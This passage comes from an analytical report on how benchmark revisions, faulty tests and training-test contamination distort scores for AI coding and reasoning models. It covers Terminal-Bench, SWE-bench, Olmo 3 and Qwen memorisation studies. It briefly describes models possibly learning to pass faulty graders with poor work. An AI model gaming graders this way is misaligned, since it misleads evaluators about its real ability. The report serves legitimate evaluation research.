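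A plausible reason for the uneven effect is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that cannot solve hard tasks gains nothing when the tests start to accept correct solutions. Repairing tests can also change a measured training gain. Suppose a trained model can do a task that the starting model cannot. If a faulty test rejects every solution, both models score zero and the task adds nothing to the gain. Once the test works, the trained model gets credit and the gain rises, even though neither model has changed. A test that was too lenient has the opposite effect, because the starting model may have been getting credit for bad work.

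### How much of version 4.0 is new

Low scores on version 3.0 were partly a design goal. In its call for contributions, the Terminal-Bench team asked for 100 tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. Version 3.0 launched with 74 tasks, and the best models solved about 34% of them. Its scores therefore measure performance on tasks chosen to be too hard for most models of early 2026.

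Version 4.0 followed a month later with no new tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two that had become too easy, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions were publicly available, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It fixed 19 others and left the content of the remaining 47 unchanged. The two versions have 140 tasks in total, but only 74 are distinct, so good results on both are not two independent confirmations.

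Version 4.0 changes the time limit to eight hours for every task, and the team reports that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. They also compared two harnesses running the same OpenAI models. With GPT-5.4, the two harnesses' scores differed by about 20 points under the normal limit, and most of that gap closed with limits up to 32 times longer. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

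Training can have a similar effect to a faster harness. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to waste less time, it will raise scores under a tight time limit but have little or no effect when both models have all the time they need. The 47 tasks with unchanged content can therefore still differ as a test of speed, and a smaller gain on version 4.0 could mean that some of the earlier gain came from working faster.

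Removing easy tasks also changes scores. The team calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation, from every family, solves it in five attempts out of five. Such a task no longer separates the leading models, but it still adds to their scores. If a benchmark has $n$ tasks and a model solves a share $S$ of them, then removing $r$ tasks that it always solves lowers its score by

$$S - \frac{nS - r}{n - r} = \frac{r(1-S)}{n-r}$$

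Fable 5's score of 33.8% on version 3.0 corresponds to 25 of 74 tasks. If two tasks that it always solves were removed, its score would fall to 23 of 72, or 31.9%, with no change in ability. A weaker model that solved 4 of the 74, including those two, would fall from 5.4% to 2.8%, about half its former score.

Updates also change gains, sometimes in the opposite direction from scores. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a starting model solves 60 and the trained model solves 70. The maintainers then remove 40 tasks that both models solve. The scores fall to 33.3% (20 of 60) and 50% (30 of 60), while the gain grows from 10 to 16.7 percentage points. But a starting model well behind the leading ones may have failed some of the saturated tasks and learned to solve them in training. Removing those tasks removes that part of the gain. An evaluator with per-task results can avoid the problem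 by comparing the models only on tasks that both versions contain.

### When an old result is still valid

Since so little of version 4.0 was new, it may seem odd that it was not called 3.1. The maintainers explain that they have adopted semantic versioning, a convention from software development in which each part of a version number has a fixed meaning. Their numbers have three parts, and the part that goes up determines what must happen to existing results:

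| Part that goes up | Typical changes | Existing results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools, time or hardware limits | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Stricter or more lenient tests, closed loopholes | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, fixed versions of outside software | Keep as they are |

An agent might have acted differently with different instructions or a longer time limit, so its old attempt is no longer a valid answer once either changes. When only the tests change, evaluators can regrade the old attempt because the change cannot affect finished work. Terminal-Bench makes this practical from version 3.0 onwards by saving the agent's output and testing it in a separate environment.

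Version 2.1 was released before the current numbering rule was adopted. The maintainers rewrote the instructions of 11 tasks and raised time or hardware limits on others, so under that rule it would have been version 3.0. The change from 2.1 to 3.0 introduced a new set of tasks, while the change from 3.0 to 4.0 introduced none. A change in the first number therefore means that old results are invalid, but not necessarily that the tasks are unfamiliar to the model.

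Under the rule, a developer who wants to claim transfer must run the starting model again on version 4.0, even if they already have its result on version 3.0. Shaw similarly advises developers to cite the exact version and compare scores only within that version's leaderboard.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

Faulty tasks are common in other benchmarks too. Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit to 34 tasks from a collection that draws on 29 other benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks the audit flagged and found defects it had missed. The most consequential audits were of SWE-bench, which gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix.

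SWE-bench Verified was itself a revision of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed. Developers soon used it as a standard measure of models' programming ability. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

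OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 often failed, though writers sometimes apply it to the whole benchmark.

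The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix can still fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had been trained on the problems. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns to get them to reveal details of each task. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answers itself. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers.

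The two problems reinforce each other because a model that remembers the original fix also remembers names that the tests require but the description omits. It can therefore pass a task that a more capable model without this memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the task description omitted and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that further progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The audit is strong evidence that exposure helped on some tasks, but it does not estimate how much of any model's score came from memory.

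OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Others kept using the older benchmark, with changes. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, using a harness it upgraded substantially in February 2026. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different sets of tasks or different harnesses, with no new version number to show the change.

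Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were at first far lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs reported that most top models solved over 70% of Verified, while the two best on the public part of Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved about 23%. Scale AI had chosen open-source projects for Pro whose licences discourage commercial use in training, so memorisation of the older benchmark may explain some of the difference of nearly 50 points, but not necessarily all of it.

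A model that had seen neither benchmark would very likely score lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, because Pro's tasks are longer. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that fixes average 107 lines of code across four files, compared with 12 lines in a single file on typical earlier benchmarks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Pro's public set covers four programming languages, whereas Verified has only Python. Faulty tests on Pro lowered scores further. Memorisation may well account for part of the drop from Verified to Pro, but how much cannot be worked out from the two overall scores.

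OpenAI later audited Pro as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Hanks (2026) reported the withdrawal in August 2026 in *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide for users.

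An honest score on Pro could exceed 70% even if, as estimated, 30% of the tasks are broken. By the time of the audit, the best score had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents classed as broken. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed; the engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark had this fault. In other cases, a model may have guessed what a vague description left out, or remembered it. Repairing Pro would therefore raise scores where the tests were too strict and lower them where they were too lenient.

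The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), a model report from November, cites a revised version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Pro v2, described in its subtitle as "cleaner" and "harder-to-game". If the new version both fixes overly strict tests and closes loopholes, the effects on the overall score will partly cancel out, so a model's total could stay almost the same while the set of tasks it passes changes considerably.

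## What does "no overlap" between training and test tasks guarantee?

To measure a gain on unfamiliar tasks, an evaluator has to know which tasks of the new version the model has already met. Developers often deal with this in a single sentence, stating that their training tasks do not overlap with the test. How much that sentence is worth depends on the check behind it. The table ranks five such checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, by how well they rule out that someone copied the test into the training data:

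| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different names or identifiers | Almost nothing | The same task under another name |
| String matching | Copies with the same wording | Rewordings and translations |
| Embedding search with a judge | Most copies and rewordings among the pairs it retrieves | Pairs the search never retrieves, and data nobody searched |
| Separate authorship | Direct reuse of test tasks | Authors who have read the test or drew on the same older material |
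| Training data collected before the test's release | Any copying of new test tasks | Older tasks that the test itself repeats |

The last two checks concern only where tasks came from, not their content. Two people can independently write nearly the same task, and a model trained on one will probably do better on the other. Only the third check helps much against this kind of resemblance.

### Identifiers and shared wording

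An identifier can be a task number, a dataset name or a code computed from the text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, computed a 40-character code for each problem in many mathematics training sets. Identical problems get the same code, but changing a single character produces a different one. The team therefore also searched by meaning and checked problems manually, and traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources, such as a competition or a website. Most of the datasets were filtered or rewritten versions of the same material, and several included whole benchmarks, among them Omni-MATH and HARP. A different dataset name is therefore very weak evidence that the problems are different.

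String matching looks for runs of $n$ consecutive words, called $n$-grams, that appear in both the training and test data. A typical filter discards a training item that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item. Suppose a test item is "A tank holds 240 litres. A pump empties it at 8 litres per minute. How long does this take?" and a training item is "If 8 litres drain from a 240-litre tank every minute, after how many minutes will it be empty?" The problem and the answer are the same, but the longest shared run is two words, so the filter would keep the training item.

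Most published methods of decontamination, the removal of training items that match test items, compare strings. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every named method does this. Only the Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a check based on meaning, and it does not describe the method.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

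$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. An auditor retrieves the training items most similar to each test item, and a judge, usually another language model, then decides which of them pose the same problem.

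The choice of judge matters more than one might expect. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared several removal rules on six benchmarks and 16 open collections of mathematics problems for RLVR, which hold about 1.67 million items in all. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the similarity scores or each other's labels. The table below shows how the rules performed on the 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final test, and its last column gives the number of items each rule would remove from all 16 collections.

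| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real overlaps | Real overlaps found | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or shared wording | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Judge's verdict on uncertain pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

An exact-match filter can therefore remove every copy it finds and still leave more than nine in ten of the known overlaps in place. A loose similarity threshold finds nearly all of them but also removes much harmless material. In a separate sample of 80 training items, the 0.80 threshold removed 59, and the reviewers found that 52 of those were different problems. Mathematics problems often share a template, and an embedding does not reliably distinguish a reworded problem from one with different numbers and a different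 answer.

Xin could measure the judge's 98% only against overlaps that one of the searches had proposed. Pairs without much shared wording were proposed only if their similarity was at least 0.80, so the 99% in the fourth row is almost automatic. Spiesberger and colleagues, who worked mostly with programming tasks and used another embedding model, found that the share of real duplicates was already rising steeply at similarities between 0.4 and 0.7. The two similarity scales are not directly comparable, but a search that starts at 0.80 may well exclude many duplicates before they reach the judge.

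Counts of contamination have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues compared the training sets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaked items, which they defined as items at least 90% similar to a test problem. Some differed from the test problem only in formatting, and others were light rewrites. The team thinks the true number could be higher, because it also saw near-identical problems at around 80% similarity, particularly ones converted from multiple choice. The number could also be lower, since at a threshold of 0.90, only 67% of the flagged pairs in Xin's final test were real overlaps, and only 22% in the larger group used for calibration.

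The auditors also disagree about what counts as overlap. Xin's reviewers did not count a training problem that shared a test problem's template but had different numbers and a different answer. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test item but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Many problems with changed numbers would meet that definition. The narrow definition is adequate for showing that a model has not memorised the answers, but the wider one is more appropriate for claiming that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem.

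### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in a model's answers. Olmo 3's developers published theirs, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for duplicates of four benchmarks. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages of one model in the family, about 260 gigabytes of text. For two programming benchmarks, they took the closest 0.1% of matches to each test item and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of these per training dataset. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs Gemini had flagged.

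Every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the 468 problems in a test set from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The team calls these figures lower bounds because it searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms push the figures up. Each problem was compared with 100 candidates from each of five datasets, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of pairs would produce about five false duplicates per problem, unless the second check removed them. On hand-labelled pairs, the first judge's false-alarm rate was at most 5.5% for any type of pair.

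This hardly affects the MBPP result, because 90% of its tasks already had a duplicate as their closest match. Only 28% of CodeForces tasks did, and the rise to 76% comes from checking lower-ranked matches, where the figure depends more on the judges' accuracy.

The duplicates were also of very different kinds. A language model sorted 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by their main type of resemblance:

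| The training item is | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word the same | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| A rewording in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| The same task in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

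One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch in a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem is a case of the second. Solving the first this way would probably count as knowing a standard method. The 76% for CodeForces therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the test had leaked in the ordinary sense, since only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs were copies, rewordings or translations.

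Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single method, the GPT-4 report's search for a shared 50-character string, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. No single method removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

These percentages are low partly because of what the team tested. The makers of Olmo 3 had already filtered their data, which presumably removed some of the easily detected copies, and no string filter can detect a different problem that needs the same algorithm. Still, nearly word-for-word copies made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, so the combined methods must have missed some of those too.

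The clearest case of overlap involved exact copies, so identifying it required no judgement about meaning. The reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct model contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo 3 report gives scores. The developers have since corrected the error. String matching can find such copies, so the problem was presumably how the developers applied it.

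The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement-learning stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles are the likely reason. That is plausible, but 4.5 points is a small gain for a model trained on half of the test, and the same stage included many other tasks. Comparing the gain on the copied puzzles with the gain on the rest would largely settle the question.

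### How much duplicates raise a score

Finding duplicates does not show that they helped. The MuSR experiment mentioned earlier, with duplicates of one half of the benchmark and a related benchmark as a control, was one of three that the same team ran on Olmo 3. All three used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. The main results were:

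| Benchmark and training items | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no extra training | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| **ZebraLogic**, no extra training | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| **MBPP**, no extra training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
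| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

For each benchmark, the first row repeats a single starting score for both halves.

The MuSR items here are murder mysteries with two suspects. Accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to about 87%, so memory of particular mysteries explains little of the gain. The model had evidently learned how to handle this type of puzzle, which is a shallow form of generalisation.

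For the half without duplicates, however, the training items were just more mysteries of the same type, so it is not clear that duplication itself mattered. The team tried to separate the effect of duplication from that of task type by training on the items in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates, and scores barely changed. But the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and a manual review found nothing that resembled a MuSR problem. Newly generated mysteries, based on none of the test items, would have made a better comparison.

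Some of the gain also came from the quality of the worked answers. In a shorter run with exact duplicates, accuracy reached 87.1% with answers from Claude Opus 4.5 but 82.5% with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. RLVR usually has no teacher model to supply worked answers, so gains of this size may not carry over to it.

MBPP does not fit the pattern. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, and they also raised the control, a similar set of Python tasks called HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. HumanEval is the most suitable of the three controls because it is the only one that closely resembles its benchmark. The model was close to guessing on the MuSR control, and the ZebraLogic control tests science knowledge. The increase on HumanEval suggests transfer, but it is only a little over two standard errors, so the evidence is not overwhelming.

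The ZebraLogic results don't support either reading very well. Paraphrasing the puzzles hardly changed the score, but paraphrasing them, reordering the clues and swapping categories together lowered it by almost 9 points. About half of the puzzles were in the model's reinforcement-learning data before the experiment began.

A further experiment used a more realistic dose. Among the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP task, about 40% were real duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. The team mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate, and trained three models for ten passes over the data. Their scores on the mysteries without duplicates were:

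| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | +11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the effect appeared in three different models. However, the dose may not have been realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose short exercises resemble a lot of ordinary code, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries also add up to 500 of the 10,000 training items, so one item in twenty was a murder mystery, a much larger share than "4 in 10,000" suggests.

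For Olmo 3, the result also depends on how many passes the model was trained for. After five passes, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same on these mysteries (56.5% and 57.4%). By the tenth, the contaminated version had risen to 62.4% and the clean one had fallen to 51.0%, so about half of the gap came from the clean model getting worse.

### Who wrote the tasks, and when

Auditors can search for overlap only in data they can read, and many RLVR projects start from a model whose pretraining data is closed. If test problems leaked into that data, training on clean reinforcement-learning tasks does not undo the leak. For example, an earlier leak apparently lets Qwen2.5 models complete problems from the MATH-500 benchmark from memory. When nobody can search the data, developers have to rely on what they know about its origin.

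Separate authorship means that the people who wrote the training tasks did not write the test or copy from it. Mehta and colleagues' 1,700 expert-written tasks, for example, were made specifically for training. But a public test may still influence what other experts think a good task looks like. Even authors who have never seen the test read the same textbooks and solve the same everyday problems as those who wrote it. One of the MBPP duplicates in Olmo's data is a short piece of C code that computes the volume of a sphere, and its author was very probably not thinking of a benchmark.

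Dates are stronger evidence. If a developer froze the training data before the test was published, nothing in that data can have been copied from the published test. This has to be true for every stage of training, including the pretraining of the starting model. The relevant date for each task is when it first appeared, which can be long before the release of the benchmark version that contains it. As described above, Terminal-Bench 3.0 has a task with the same name as one in version 2.0.

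Even with correct dates, a new test can contain near-copies of older problems. MBPP, published in 2021, includes a task to reverse only the vowels in a string. One of the matches in Olmo's data is a Java program that does this, with a comment dating it to 2018. A developer who collected training data in 2020 could have included that program and still truthfully stated that the data was older than the test. Contest problems carry the same risk, because a setter who puts a new story around a standard algorithm creates a problem that already has older near-copies.

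A release date works best together with a search. The date rules out copying, and comparing the new test with the older training data shows how many of its tasks are new in substance. The release date of Terminal-Bench 3 makes it very unlikely that Mehta and colleagues' training tasks copied the benchmark's new ones, but it does not show how different the two sets of tasks are.

### A new task with an old grader

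An agentic task has several parts, and a developer can reuse one without the others. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. AI agents generated the training tasks, each with a program that awards the score by checking the computer's final state. The best model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose by about 25 points to 68.7%.

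The team's audit compared the training tasks with OSWorld and with ScienceBoard, which tests the use of scientific software. It reports each kind of overlap separately:

| Kind of overlap | OSWorld (1,049 training tasks) | ScienceBoard (825 training tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copy of a task | 0 | 0 |
| Identical instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly the same objective | 2 (0.19%) | 3 (0.36%) |
| Identical grader | 22 (2.10%) | 0 |

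It would have been true to say that no training task copied a test task, but readers would not have learned about the 22 shared graders. Lv and colleagues describe these as general templates that suit many tasks. This is reasonable, since one program can check the font in any number of presentations. Reuse still matters in reinforcement learning because the grader determines which attempts are reinforced. When experts reviewed 100 attempts at the generated OSWorld tasks, they found that the graders had accepted 9 that they considered failures. If the same faulty grader is used in both training and testing, the model can learn to pass it with poor work and then get credit for that work in the test.

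Grader reuse affects 2.1% of the training tasks, so it is unlikely to explain most of a 25-point gain. The audit has two other limits. It counted a task as a near-copy only if the instructions had a similarity of at least 0.90. It also covered 1,049 training tasks, but the paper elsewhere describes a pool of nearly 3,000, so the model may have practised on tasks that were not audited.

The audit also did not count a training task as leakage if an existing task or environment had inspired it, as long as the objective and the grader were new. The generated tasks cover all ten application areas of OSWorld. This is a sensible way to train a computer-using model, but it means that the model can practise the types of task in the test thoroughly even when overlap is very low.

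### Familiarity without any shared task

ARC-AGI was designed so that nobody could prepare for its tasks in advance. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out a rule from them and apply it to a new grid. Official scores come from tasks that are not public. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that current models still benefit from having seen similar tasks.

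Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can get better at the hidden ARC tasks through training even if none of them leaked. Reasoning models can adapt to problems some distance from their training data if they know the general area well. Developers train on large amounts of public data, and the public and hidden ARC tasks come from much the same distribution, so a model can become good at ARC-like tasks in general. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting and believe it is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell whether developers intend it.

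Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as plain numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours in ARC's scheme. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that the familiarity raised its score, and the report acknowledges that it cannot measure the size of the effect. Retesting the model on the same puzzles with the numbers shuffled might provide a first estimate, at least of how much it depends on the usual notation.

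Keeping tasks private also does not fully protect them. Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, and the report notes that one of ARC-AGI-2's two hidden sets carries some risk of leakage for this reason.

In an earlier post on the competition, ARC Prize (2025) describes the new ability to adapt as "real progress". This makes "overfitting" a somewhat awkward term, because an overfitted model in the classical sense does badly on unseen data, while these models do well on unseen ARC tasks. It is unclear whether they would do equally well on puzzles that test the same ability in an unfamiliar form. The organisers responded by developing ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with interactive games.

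### Is it wrong to train on a whole type of task?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, which is that covering a type of task in training is a good aim. Developers may no longer be trying to build a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks, and may instead want to include every common task in the training data. If the resulting model is useful, its users may not care much that its generalisation is shallow.

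They accept this as a valid position, with two reservations. Developers should say openly that they have given up the usual separation of training and test conditions, and a model that interpolates between known examples may still behave differently from one that can handle something new.

The reply is strongest when the future work is known. A company that wants help with spreadsheets has good reason to train on spreadsheet tasks, and a score on unseen spreadsheet tasks fairly predicts how the model will perform for its customers. The reply is much weaker when people treat the score as evidence of general reasoning, or use it to predict performance on kinds of work that nobody thought to include.

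A gain that comes from training on a type of task should persist on a newer version of a benchmark that contains new problems of the same type, even if none of them appear in the training data. The gain should shrink if the newer version introduces types of task that the training did not cover. An overlap check could find no copies in either case, so the evaluator also needs to know which types of task the training included.

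## Can reinforcement learning seem to work because the model had already seen the test?

An overlap check on the reinforcement-learning tasks leaves out everything the starting model read earlier. If the test was in that earlier text, training might raise the score just by making the model more likely to produce answers it already knows. In 2025 many researchers came to suspect this because of a strange result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward, most of which did not require the answer to be correct. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at 49.4% and rose with all of them:

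| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 points |

A reward is called spurious if it has little or no correlation with the correct answer, or a negative one. The wrong-answer reward favours mistakes, and the coin toss is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Gains from the coin toss are harder to explain, because GRPO's advantages average out to zero when rewards are random, so the score should on average stay the same. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, so are most of the penalised ones, so this doesn't explain the gains.

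The gains from spurious rewards also depended on the model. Meta's Llama models and OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, mostly gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were smaller on newer problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5.

### Finishing problems from their first words

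In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the older problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave the model only the beginning of each problem and had it continue with the most likely next token each time. Then they counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly.

In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ should be a perfect $n$th power, and went on to the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama completed exactly:

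| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen, given 60% | Llama, given 60% | Qwen, given 80% | Llama, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

Llama alone would be a weak control, because a model that is better at mathematics may also be better at predicting how a problem continues. Comparing the two AIME editions addresses this, because they come from the same contest and have the same style, but only the 2024 problems existed when Alibaba trained the model. A general ability to predict the text would have helped on both. The last column shows that some endings can be guessed, since even Llama completed three of the 2025 problems when given most of the text.

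With 30 problems in each edition, 20% is six problems. Six out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 39%, and none out of 30 with a true rate of up to about 10%. An exact test comparing six with none gives $p \approx 0.02$, which is only suggestive. The difference is clearer with the longer prefix, at 17 problems against 5 ($p \approx 0.003$). The evidence for memorisation is strongest on MATH-500, where the model completed the text of 273 problems from the first 60%.

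Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer, because a model can reproduce a problem's wording without producing its answer. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 72.2% with the full text. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the 30 problems correctly with either the full text or only 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly with the full text and none with 60% or less.

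Wu and colleagues compare the 53.6% with 2.4% for the basic version of Llama, which is unfair because that version answered only 1.6% of the complete problems. The version Meta trained to follow instructions is a better control. It answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so some answers can be guessed, or some of the problems also leaked into Llama's data.

The test can also miss a leak. The base version of Qwen3-14B, a later model, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, but a version with further training completed only 7.4%. Both came from the same pretrained model, so the further-trained version had probably not forgotten most of the problems. More likely, a model trained for conversation tends to answer a fragment instead of continuing it. A low completion rate is therefore only weak evidence that a model had not seen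 the problems, though a high rate is good evidence that it had.

### Training on problems that nobody had seen

If memorization explains the gains from spurious rewards, those gains should vanish on newly created problems. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They experimented separately on the 5-step and 10-step sets, using 700 problems from each for training and 300 for validation.

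The answers often have many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost never have been positive. The team instead gave partial credit for close answers. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of the 5-step problems has the answer 8586.00037. An answer of 8586 would earn almost the full reward, and 8500 would earn about 0.495, since it is off by far more than 1 but by only about 1%.

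With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems went from 5 steps to 10. Inverted rewards, which favour answers further from the truth, quickly ruined its performance. Llama also needed correct rewards to improve, and it never beat the starting model's best of 16.

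The RandomCalculation experiment shows that random rewards do not improve Qwen at everything. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two experiments differ in much more than whether Qwen had already seen the problems. Solving a MATH-500 problem involves finding a method, while RandomCalculation tests long, accurate arithmetic, and the training problems and scoring also differed. Newly written competition problems would have made a closer comparison, and the small gains on AIME 2025 are consistent with the RandomCalculation result.

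### How a chat template lowers the starting score

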